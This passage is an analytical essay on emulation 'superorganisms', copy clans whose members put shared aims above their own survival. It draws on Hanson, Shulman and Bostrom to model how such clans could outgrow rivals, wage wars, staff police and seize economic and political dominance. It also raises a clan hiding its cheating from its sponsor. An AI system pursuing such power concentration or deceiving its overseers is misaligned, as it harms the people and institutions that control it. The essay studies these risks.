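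The size of that disadvantage depends on how much clans differ at particular jobs. Suppose a team has ten equally important roles, and the productivity of the 1,000 leading clans in any one role has a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the average. The best clan for each role will be about 32 per cent more productive than average. A firm that hires the best clan for every role gets that advantage in all ten, while a firm staffed by one clan might get it in that clan's best role but can expect only average work in the other nine. The mixed team would then produce about 28 per cent more, which is close to the top of the earlier estimate of what perfectly shared goals would save. With a standard deviation of 5 per cent, its lead would be only 14 per cent. Hanson's argument therefore looks strong for varied work, but weak when a million copies all do the same job, such as answering questions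 about tax returns.

### How much loyalty, and at what scale

Hanson and Shulman both expect copies to trust one another and to fill positions that employers would hesitate to give a stranger. In Hanson's economy, copies rely on their clan to insure them, negotiate their pay and give them good advice. They can accept the end of their runs without putting the clan's aims above everything else they care about. Copies in a superorganism would put those aims first, and would accept deletion even on terms they had never agreed to.

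In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson concedes only that emulations might share values in somewhat larger groups than people do now. This is hard to reconcile with the clans he describes, which could have almost a billion members each and would already share their money, legal liability and politics. Much of their unity would come from reputation and common investments instead of devotion, but an organisation of that size would need only a little more loyalty to become very powerful.

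The difference matters most in war. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other by striking first, but would lose 90 per cent of its own population to retaliation. Self-concerned emulations would see this as a disaster, but a superorganism could accept the losses, capture the other side's resources and replace its dead from saved states. Hanson agrees that emulations need not fear death as people do, but expects them to fear the destruction that war brings. In his economy, a large clan would have members and investments in both warring cities, so it would lose heavily whichever attacked. Shulman's attacker is much more plausible if a single clan runs each government, which Hanson expects wary cities to avoid.

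## How far copy clans would displace other organisations

Cities may not want to depend on a single clan, but competition could leave them little choice. Shulman expects superorganisms to dominate unregulated markets for emulation labour. Whether this happens depends on whom they compete with, how large their advantage is, and what other groups and governments do while the superorganisms are still small.

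### Three contests

Emulations would outcompete human workers even if each emulation cared only about itself, because hardware would be cheap and copying easy. Suppose the hardware for an hour of an emulated tax lawyer's work costs $1. While she charges more than that, somebody can profit by running another copy, so her hourly fee falls towards $1, which a human lawyer can't live on. But Bostrom points out in *Superintelligence* that if property rights hold, human owners of capital could still grow richer, even as their share of the economy shrinks towards nothing.

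Shulman's argument is about competition between emulations who accept deletion and emulations who would rather survive, so a forecast that emulations will replace human workers is no evidence about which of these two groups would win. On the earlier estimates, accepting deletion roughly triples output on short tasks that need little briefing, and shared goals add between 5 and 30 per cent.

Groups copied from one template would also compete with teams copied from several. Accepting deletion gives neither side an advantage, because the members of a mixed team may be just as willing to be deleted. The single-template group has a narrower range of talents, and Bostrom leaves open whether that would outweigh the benefit of avoiding conflicts of interest. By his definition a mixed team can also be a superorganism, so superorganisms could replace nearly all self-concerned workers without any one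 clan becoming dominant.

### How a modest advantage spreads

Suppose emulations rent 1,000 machines by the month and spend everything they earn on the next month's rent. A new lineage has 10 machines and earns $120 a month from each. Its self-concerned rivals have the other 990 and earn $100 from each. Together they have $100,200 to spend, so they bid the rent up to $100.20. The new lineage can now afford almost 12 machines, and its rivals lose about two.

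At first the rivals lose little, because each of their machines earns only 20 cents less than its rent. But the rent rises as the lineage grows. Once the lineage has half the machines, the rent is $110, and its rivals can afford to keep only ten of every eleven machines they had. When the lineage has nearly all the machines, the rent approaches $120, which is more than any rival can earn from a machine.

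The lineage's progress is easiest to follow through its odds, meaning its share of the hardware divided by everybody else's. If it earns *k* times as much per machine as its rivals, its odds grow by a factor of *k* in each cycle of earning and reinvesting. After *n* cycles,

*s*<sub>*n*</sub>/(1 − *s*<sub>*n*</sub>) = *k*<sup>*n*</sup> × *s*<sub>0</sub>/(1 − *s*<sub>0</sub>)

where *s*<sub>0</sub> is its share at the start. To go from 1 per cent to 99 per cent, its odds must rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801.

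| Earnings per machine, compared with rivals | Cycles from 1 per cent to half | Cycles from 1 per cent to 99 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 times | 94 | 188 |
| 1.2 times | 25 | 50 |
| 2 times | 7 | 13 |
| 3 times | 4 | 8 |

Even a 5 per cent advantage from better teamwork would eventually make a superorganism dominant, but it might still be a minority when something else replaces emulations. Hanson roughly estimates from the pattern of earlier economic eras that an emulation economy would double in less than a month and that the era would last only a year or two. If a cycle takes a week, a lineage with a 20 per cent advantage reaches a 99 per cent share in about a year, while one with a 5 per cent advantage needs more than three and a half years. Bostrom also expects the era to be brief, because emulated researchers would soon develop better forms of AI.

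The model also assumes that everyone reinvests all they earn. If the lawyers in a lineage with a 20 per cent advantage spend a sixth of their income campaigning for fair taxation, they have no more left for hardware than their rivals do. Spending on a cause could therefore slow a superorganism's growth, unless it can postpone the spending. Bostrom expects the clans that save most to own a growing share of the economy.

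Rivals of copy clans could lose share without dying out. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, distinguishes competitors who lose their resources and die out from those who survive as a shrinking part of a growing whole. If the total number of machines grows by 25 per cent per cycle, the rivals of a lineage with a 20 per cent advantage still gain at least 4 per cent more machines in each cycle. Emulations who own their hardware are safer, since rising rents make them richer. Shulman's prediction that self-concerned emulations could no longer afford to live applies to those who depend on wages. However, Bostrom doubts that less efficient groups could protect their property from more efficient ones forever.

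### Why efficient companies have not already taken over

Some companies remain far more efficient than their competitors for decades, yet the best ones do not spread through the economy. Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* explains this by noting that evolution by selection requires things that replicate, differ from one another, and vary in success. Companies differ, and bad ones go bankrupt, but a company cannot replicate itself. A new division may have none of the qualities that made its parent successful. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* attributes this to the fact that senior officers, who supply much of a company's character, cannot split in two.

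Emulated officers could be copied, so selection among their companies would be much faster than among companies now. This applies to any company staffed by emulations, whether or not it is a superorganism. *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay about companies run entirely by AI, suggests copying whole teams whose members already work well together. A partnership of ten self-concerned lawyers from ten different clans could spread in the same way. Copying therefore explains why the best organisations would take over quickly, but not whether they would be superorganisms.

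### What would slow the spread

Rivals will try to imitate a successful lineage. If the lineage starts with 1 per cent of the hardware and a 20 per cent advantage, and its rivals close a tenth of the remaining gap in each cycle, its share never rises much above 6 per cent. If it starts with a threefold advantage that shrinks at the same rate, it ends up with over 99 per cent. So imitation would probably stop a lineage from displacing its rivals if it was only better organised, but not if it had an ability that they took a long time to learn.

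The most direct way to imitate a copy clan is to find another template who accepts deletion. If many sponsors did this, superorganisms would still spread, but they would compete with each other. Shulman allows for this when he predicts that superorganisms "of one sort or another" would dominate. That prediction is much safer than predicting that one clan would win.

A clan may be the best at only some kinds of work. Even the best clan of litigators might get no more than half of the market for tax disputes, because the two sides will probably want lawyers from different clans. A clan's advantage could also shrink as it grows, because thieves gain the most from stealing and studying the most common mind in the economy. If a 20 per cent advantage falls by half a percentage point for every percentage point of market share, it disappears when the clan reaches a 40 per cent share, and the clan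 stops growing.

### Profiting from fewer copies

A clan with a better template does not have to make as many copies as the market would support, because members with shared aims would limit copying even without patents or courts.

Suppose clients would buy a million hours of legal work a day at $1 an hour, which just covers the hardware, and 100,000 fewer for each dollar added to the price. If the lawyers copy themselves freely, the price falls to $1 and nobody makes a profit. If the clan offers only 500,000 hours, it can charge $6 and make $2.5 million a day, which it can spend on training a better template.

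A clan can limit its copies to keep its price high only if it has no close rivals. If its work costs $1 an hour and another clan can do the same work for $1.20, the first clan has to charge slightly less than $1.20. It then sells about 980,000 hours a day and makes a profit of about $196,000. A clan with a small advantage would therefore spread almost as widely as if it copied without restraint, and would earn a modest profit. It might prefer to stay small and earn much more if its advantage were large and nobody could imitate it.

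Bostrom describes how clans' choices about spending and copying could divide an economy. Some clans spend their capital and end up poor. Others make copies until their members can barely survive. A third group grows more slowly than its capital, so each member becomes richer. This complicates Shulman's claim that superorganisms would make up most of the emulation population. Members who put the clan's aims first would copy themselves only as often as those aims required, and the most powerful superorganism might not have the most members.

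### The law on deletion

Bostrom thinks superorganisms would have their greatest advantage where the law forbids employers to delete emulations or suspend them indefinitely without their consent. An employer whose workers insist on surviving would have to support them long after it stopped needing them.

Suppose a firm employs 1,000 lawyers and replaces them every year with copies of a better-trained template. If its workers are self-concerned, in the tenth year it has 9,000 former employees to support. If the law entitles them to run at full human speed, the firm needs 10,000 machines to get the work of 1,000, while a superorganism needs only 1,000. But if the law lets the firm run them at a thousandth of human speed, all 9,000 fit on nine machines. The legal minimum speed could therefore matter more than the ban itself.

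The advantage of copy clans also depends on when consent becomes final. If courts enforce the agreement that Hanson's emulations make before copying, firms with self-concerned workers can delete copies on schedule and are at little disadvantage against a superorganism. If copies can change their minds until the last minute, employers have to keep supporting those who do, and save money only on those who still consent. A law intended to protect emulations who fear death would then give the most help to the superorganisms that compete with them.

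A government could close this gap by forbidding voluntary deletion as well. Devoted copies might respond by offering to run so slowly that they used almost no hardware, so the government would also need to set a minimum speed that workers could not waive.

Bostrom expects superorganisms to have a smaller advantage, though perhaps still some, where employers may delete any emulation. Their employers would still not have to overcome resistance, and would get workers who tolerate long hours, stay out of office politics and need little supervision. Hanson's contracts would compete best under this kind of law.

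### Taxes, bans and competition between countries

Governments could also make superorganisms less profitable. Bostrom's 2004 paper discusses a similar problem, in which efficient but joyless minds displace minds that enjoy their lives. He argues that society partly decides which types succeed, and he prefers taxes and subsidies to a ban because the efficient type could still work where it is most useful. A tax of one sixth on a superorganism's output would cancel a 20 per cent advantage. A threefold advantage would require a tax of two thirds, which would give the superorganism a strong reason to move abroad.

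Shulman thinks competition between countries would defeat such policies. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, but the one that allows superorganisms doubles its economy every four weeks and the one that restricts them every five. After a year, the first economy is six times as large as the second. Shulman expects the second country either to give up its restrictions or to fall under the influence of the first, perhaps by force. Bostrom reaches the same conclusion about his joyless minds. He thinks only a singleton could sustain such a policy, because it would have no outside competitors.

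Countries now keep expensive labour and safety laws for generations without losing their independence, but their economies grow by a few per cent a year, so the losses from a bad policy take decades to add up. The argument depends on how much of the economy superorganisms would improve. If they were three times as productive on a tenth of all work and no better at the rest, a country that banned them would give up only about 7 per cent of its output. It might well accept that, particularly if it could buy the same services from abroad.

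Restrictions would be hard to enforce even if every country agreed to them. Hanson accepts that strong global regulation of copying could keep wages above the cost of hardware, but says the surveillance it would need is hard to manage. Shulman suggests that the police might themselves have to be emulations, perhaps members of a superorganism, to keep their values stable; a government might therefore have to create a superorganism before it could enforce a ban on them.

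### A war that kills nine in ten

In Shulman's example of two hostile powers, retaliation for a first strike would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants. A superorganism could accept this because it could replace them, if it still had their saved states and enough hardware to run them. The saved states are easy to protect. If the attacker keeps copies in 100 places, each with a one-in-ten chance of surviving, at least one copy will almost certainly survive. Hardware is harder to protect, and if retaliation also destroys 90 per cent of it, the attacker has to double what remains more than three times to recover. At one doubling every four weeks, that takes about 13 weeks, or longer if its factories are damaged more heavily than its other buildings.

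If there are only two powers in the world, the attacker has those 13 weeks. But a third power that began at the same size and stayed out of the war would now be ten times as large as the attacker and could dictate terms. The example therefore works best when only two powers are left, or when the attacker can disable every rival at once.

Shulman expects the attacker to rebuild with what it captures, so the attack must also leave something worth taking, such as energy supplies or raw materials. The defender can also use backups. If it has hidden saved states in other countries, with allies who have promised to run them, it will survive the destruction of its territory.

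Bostrom makes the argument about digital minds in general, not just superorganisms. He argues that a counterattack that killed nine tenths of a population would hardly deter it if redundant backups could restore the dead immediately. A self-concerned emulation with a snapshot from five minutes ago might take the same view, if she regards restoration as survival and trusts her government to restore her. In that case, the difference between a superorganism and a self-concerned population is smaller than Shulman suggests. The difference would be greatest if the self-concerned emulations regard restoration as death, or suspect that somebody else will get the first new machines.

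Even a group with no fear of death would rather get what it wants without losing its hardware. Its indifference to casualties may be most useful for making threats, because a rival whose members value their own survival would have good reason to believe them and make concessions. A standoff between two superorganisms would be more dangerous, since neither could deter the other by threatening lives. They would most need the joint inspection teams that Shulman proposes.

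### Police and armies that do not refuse

Rulers now depend on large numbers of people who might not obey. Suppose a president orders an illegal crackdown that needs 1,000 officers, each officer has a 1 per cent chance of refusing, and a single public refusal would stop it. If the officers decide independently, the chance that all obey is about 1 in 23,000. If they are fresh copies of one saved state and receive the order in the same way, they will nearly always decide alike, so the chance that all obey is close to 99 per cent.

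The same uniformity could protect a constitution. If the state's founders choose a template who refuses illegal orders, the whole police force will refuse to help a president seize power. Shulman mentions both possibilities, and adds that such forces could prevent the development of weapons of mass destruction or enforce rules on experiments with emulations. Bostrom thinks the first effect would be to consolidate power, and possibly to concentrate it in fewer hands. That seems likely, because the people already in power would usually choose the template.

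The very close supervision that Shulman imagines would take up half the country's hardware if every resident had a watcher running at the same speed. A rival country that used almost no hardware for surveillance would have twice the share of its hardware left to reinvest, and on the model above it could grow from 1 per cent of their combined hardware to 99 per cent in 13 cycles. A tyranny could therefore watch everybody if it had no competitors, but would have to rely on occasional inspections if it had serious ones.

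### How large a group with shared aims could grow

Companies benefit from size in many ways, but they usually stop growing at some point. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Wei Dai argues that this is because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Dai expects a company staffed by copies of one AI, all loyal to its chief executive, to avoid nearly all the costs of differing values and so grow much larger. A country might go further and put all its productive resources under one such system, which Dai thinks could let it outcompete countries that refused to.

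*What fully automated firms will look like* accepts that companies would become much larger, but not that one company must absorb the whole economy. Drawing on Branwen's essay, it argues that any internal plan needs some outside measure of success, which profits and losses now provide. A clan that did all the work in an economy would have no competitors to compare itself with, and could follow a bad plan for a long time before noticing. The essay also argues that copying would worsen a conflict of interest, because the copies who run the company would know almost everything about it while its shareholders would know no more than they do now. A sponsor might no longer have to worry about its lawyers cheating one another, but be unable to tell whether the whole clan was cheating the sponsor.

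Hanson's main objection to very large superorganisms is that, historically, shared values have held much better in small groups than in large ones. He argues in *Shulman On Superorgs* that even if sharing values more widely were worth the drawbacks, that would justify groups somewhat larger than today's, not a group that included everyone.

How much larger copy clans could grow than other organisations depends on what makes their members' shared values harder to maintain. When every worker starts from one saved state, resetting each one takes no more work in a clan of a billion than in a clan of a thousand, so headcount alone need not weaken those values. The number of different jobs is a more serious limit. If a clan has a separate template for each trade and checks that every pair still agrees, ten trades require 45 comparisons and a thousand require almost 500,000. Comparing each template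 only with the original would take far fewer, but somebody would still have to decide which changes were disloyalty and which were useful learning. A clan might therefore have a billion loyal members in ten trades and still be unable to run an economy that needs a thousand trades.

### Stopping a dominant clan

Other groups would resist a clan's takeover. They could refuse to rent it hardware, share their training methods with each other, or buy from it only when they had no choice. Bostrom's 2004 paper suggests that advanced minds fighting over resources might be able to commit permanently to an alliance, so less efficient minds could survive by joining the winning side. Rivals would have to recognise the danger early. A clan with a 20 per cent advantage takes about 12 cycles to grow from a tenth of the hardware to half of it, while one with a threefold advantage takes two.

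Ordinary competition law would also work poorly against superorganisms. When a court breaks up a company, it relies on the new companies having different owners who each want their own profits. If a court divided a superorganism into ten law firms, the lawyers in all ten would still want the same outcome, and each could guess what the others would charge without contacting them. A more effective law would limit the share of hardware that copies of any one template could use, or require important institutions to employ several clans.

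Such limits would have to apply in every country where the clan could rent machines. They would be easiest to introduce while the clan was still small and its advantage uncertain, but governments would also have the least reason to act then. Once the clan's copies staffed the police and armies of several countries, only another singleton would be strong enough to enforce the limits.
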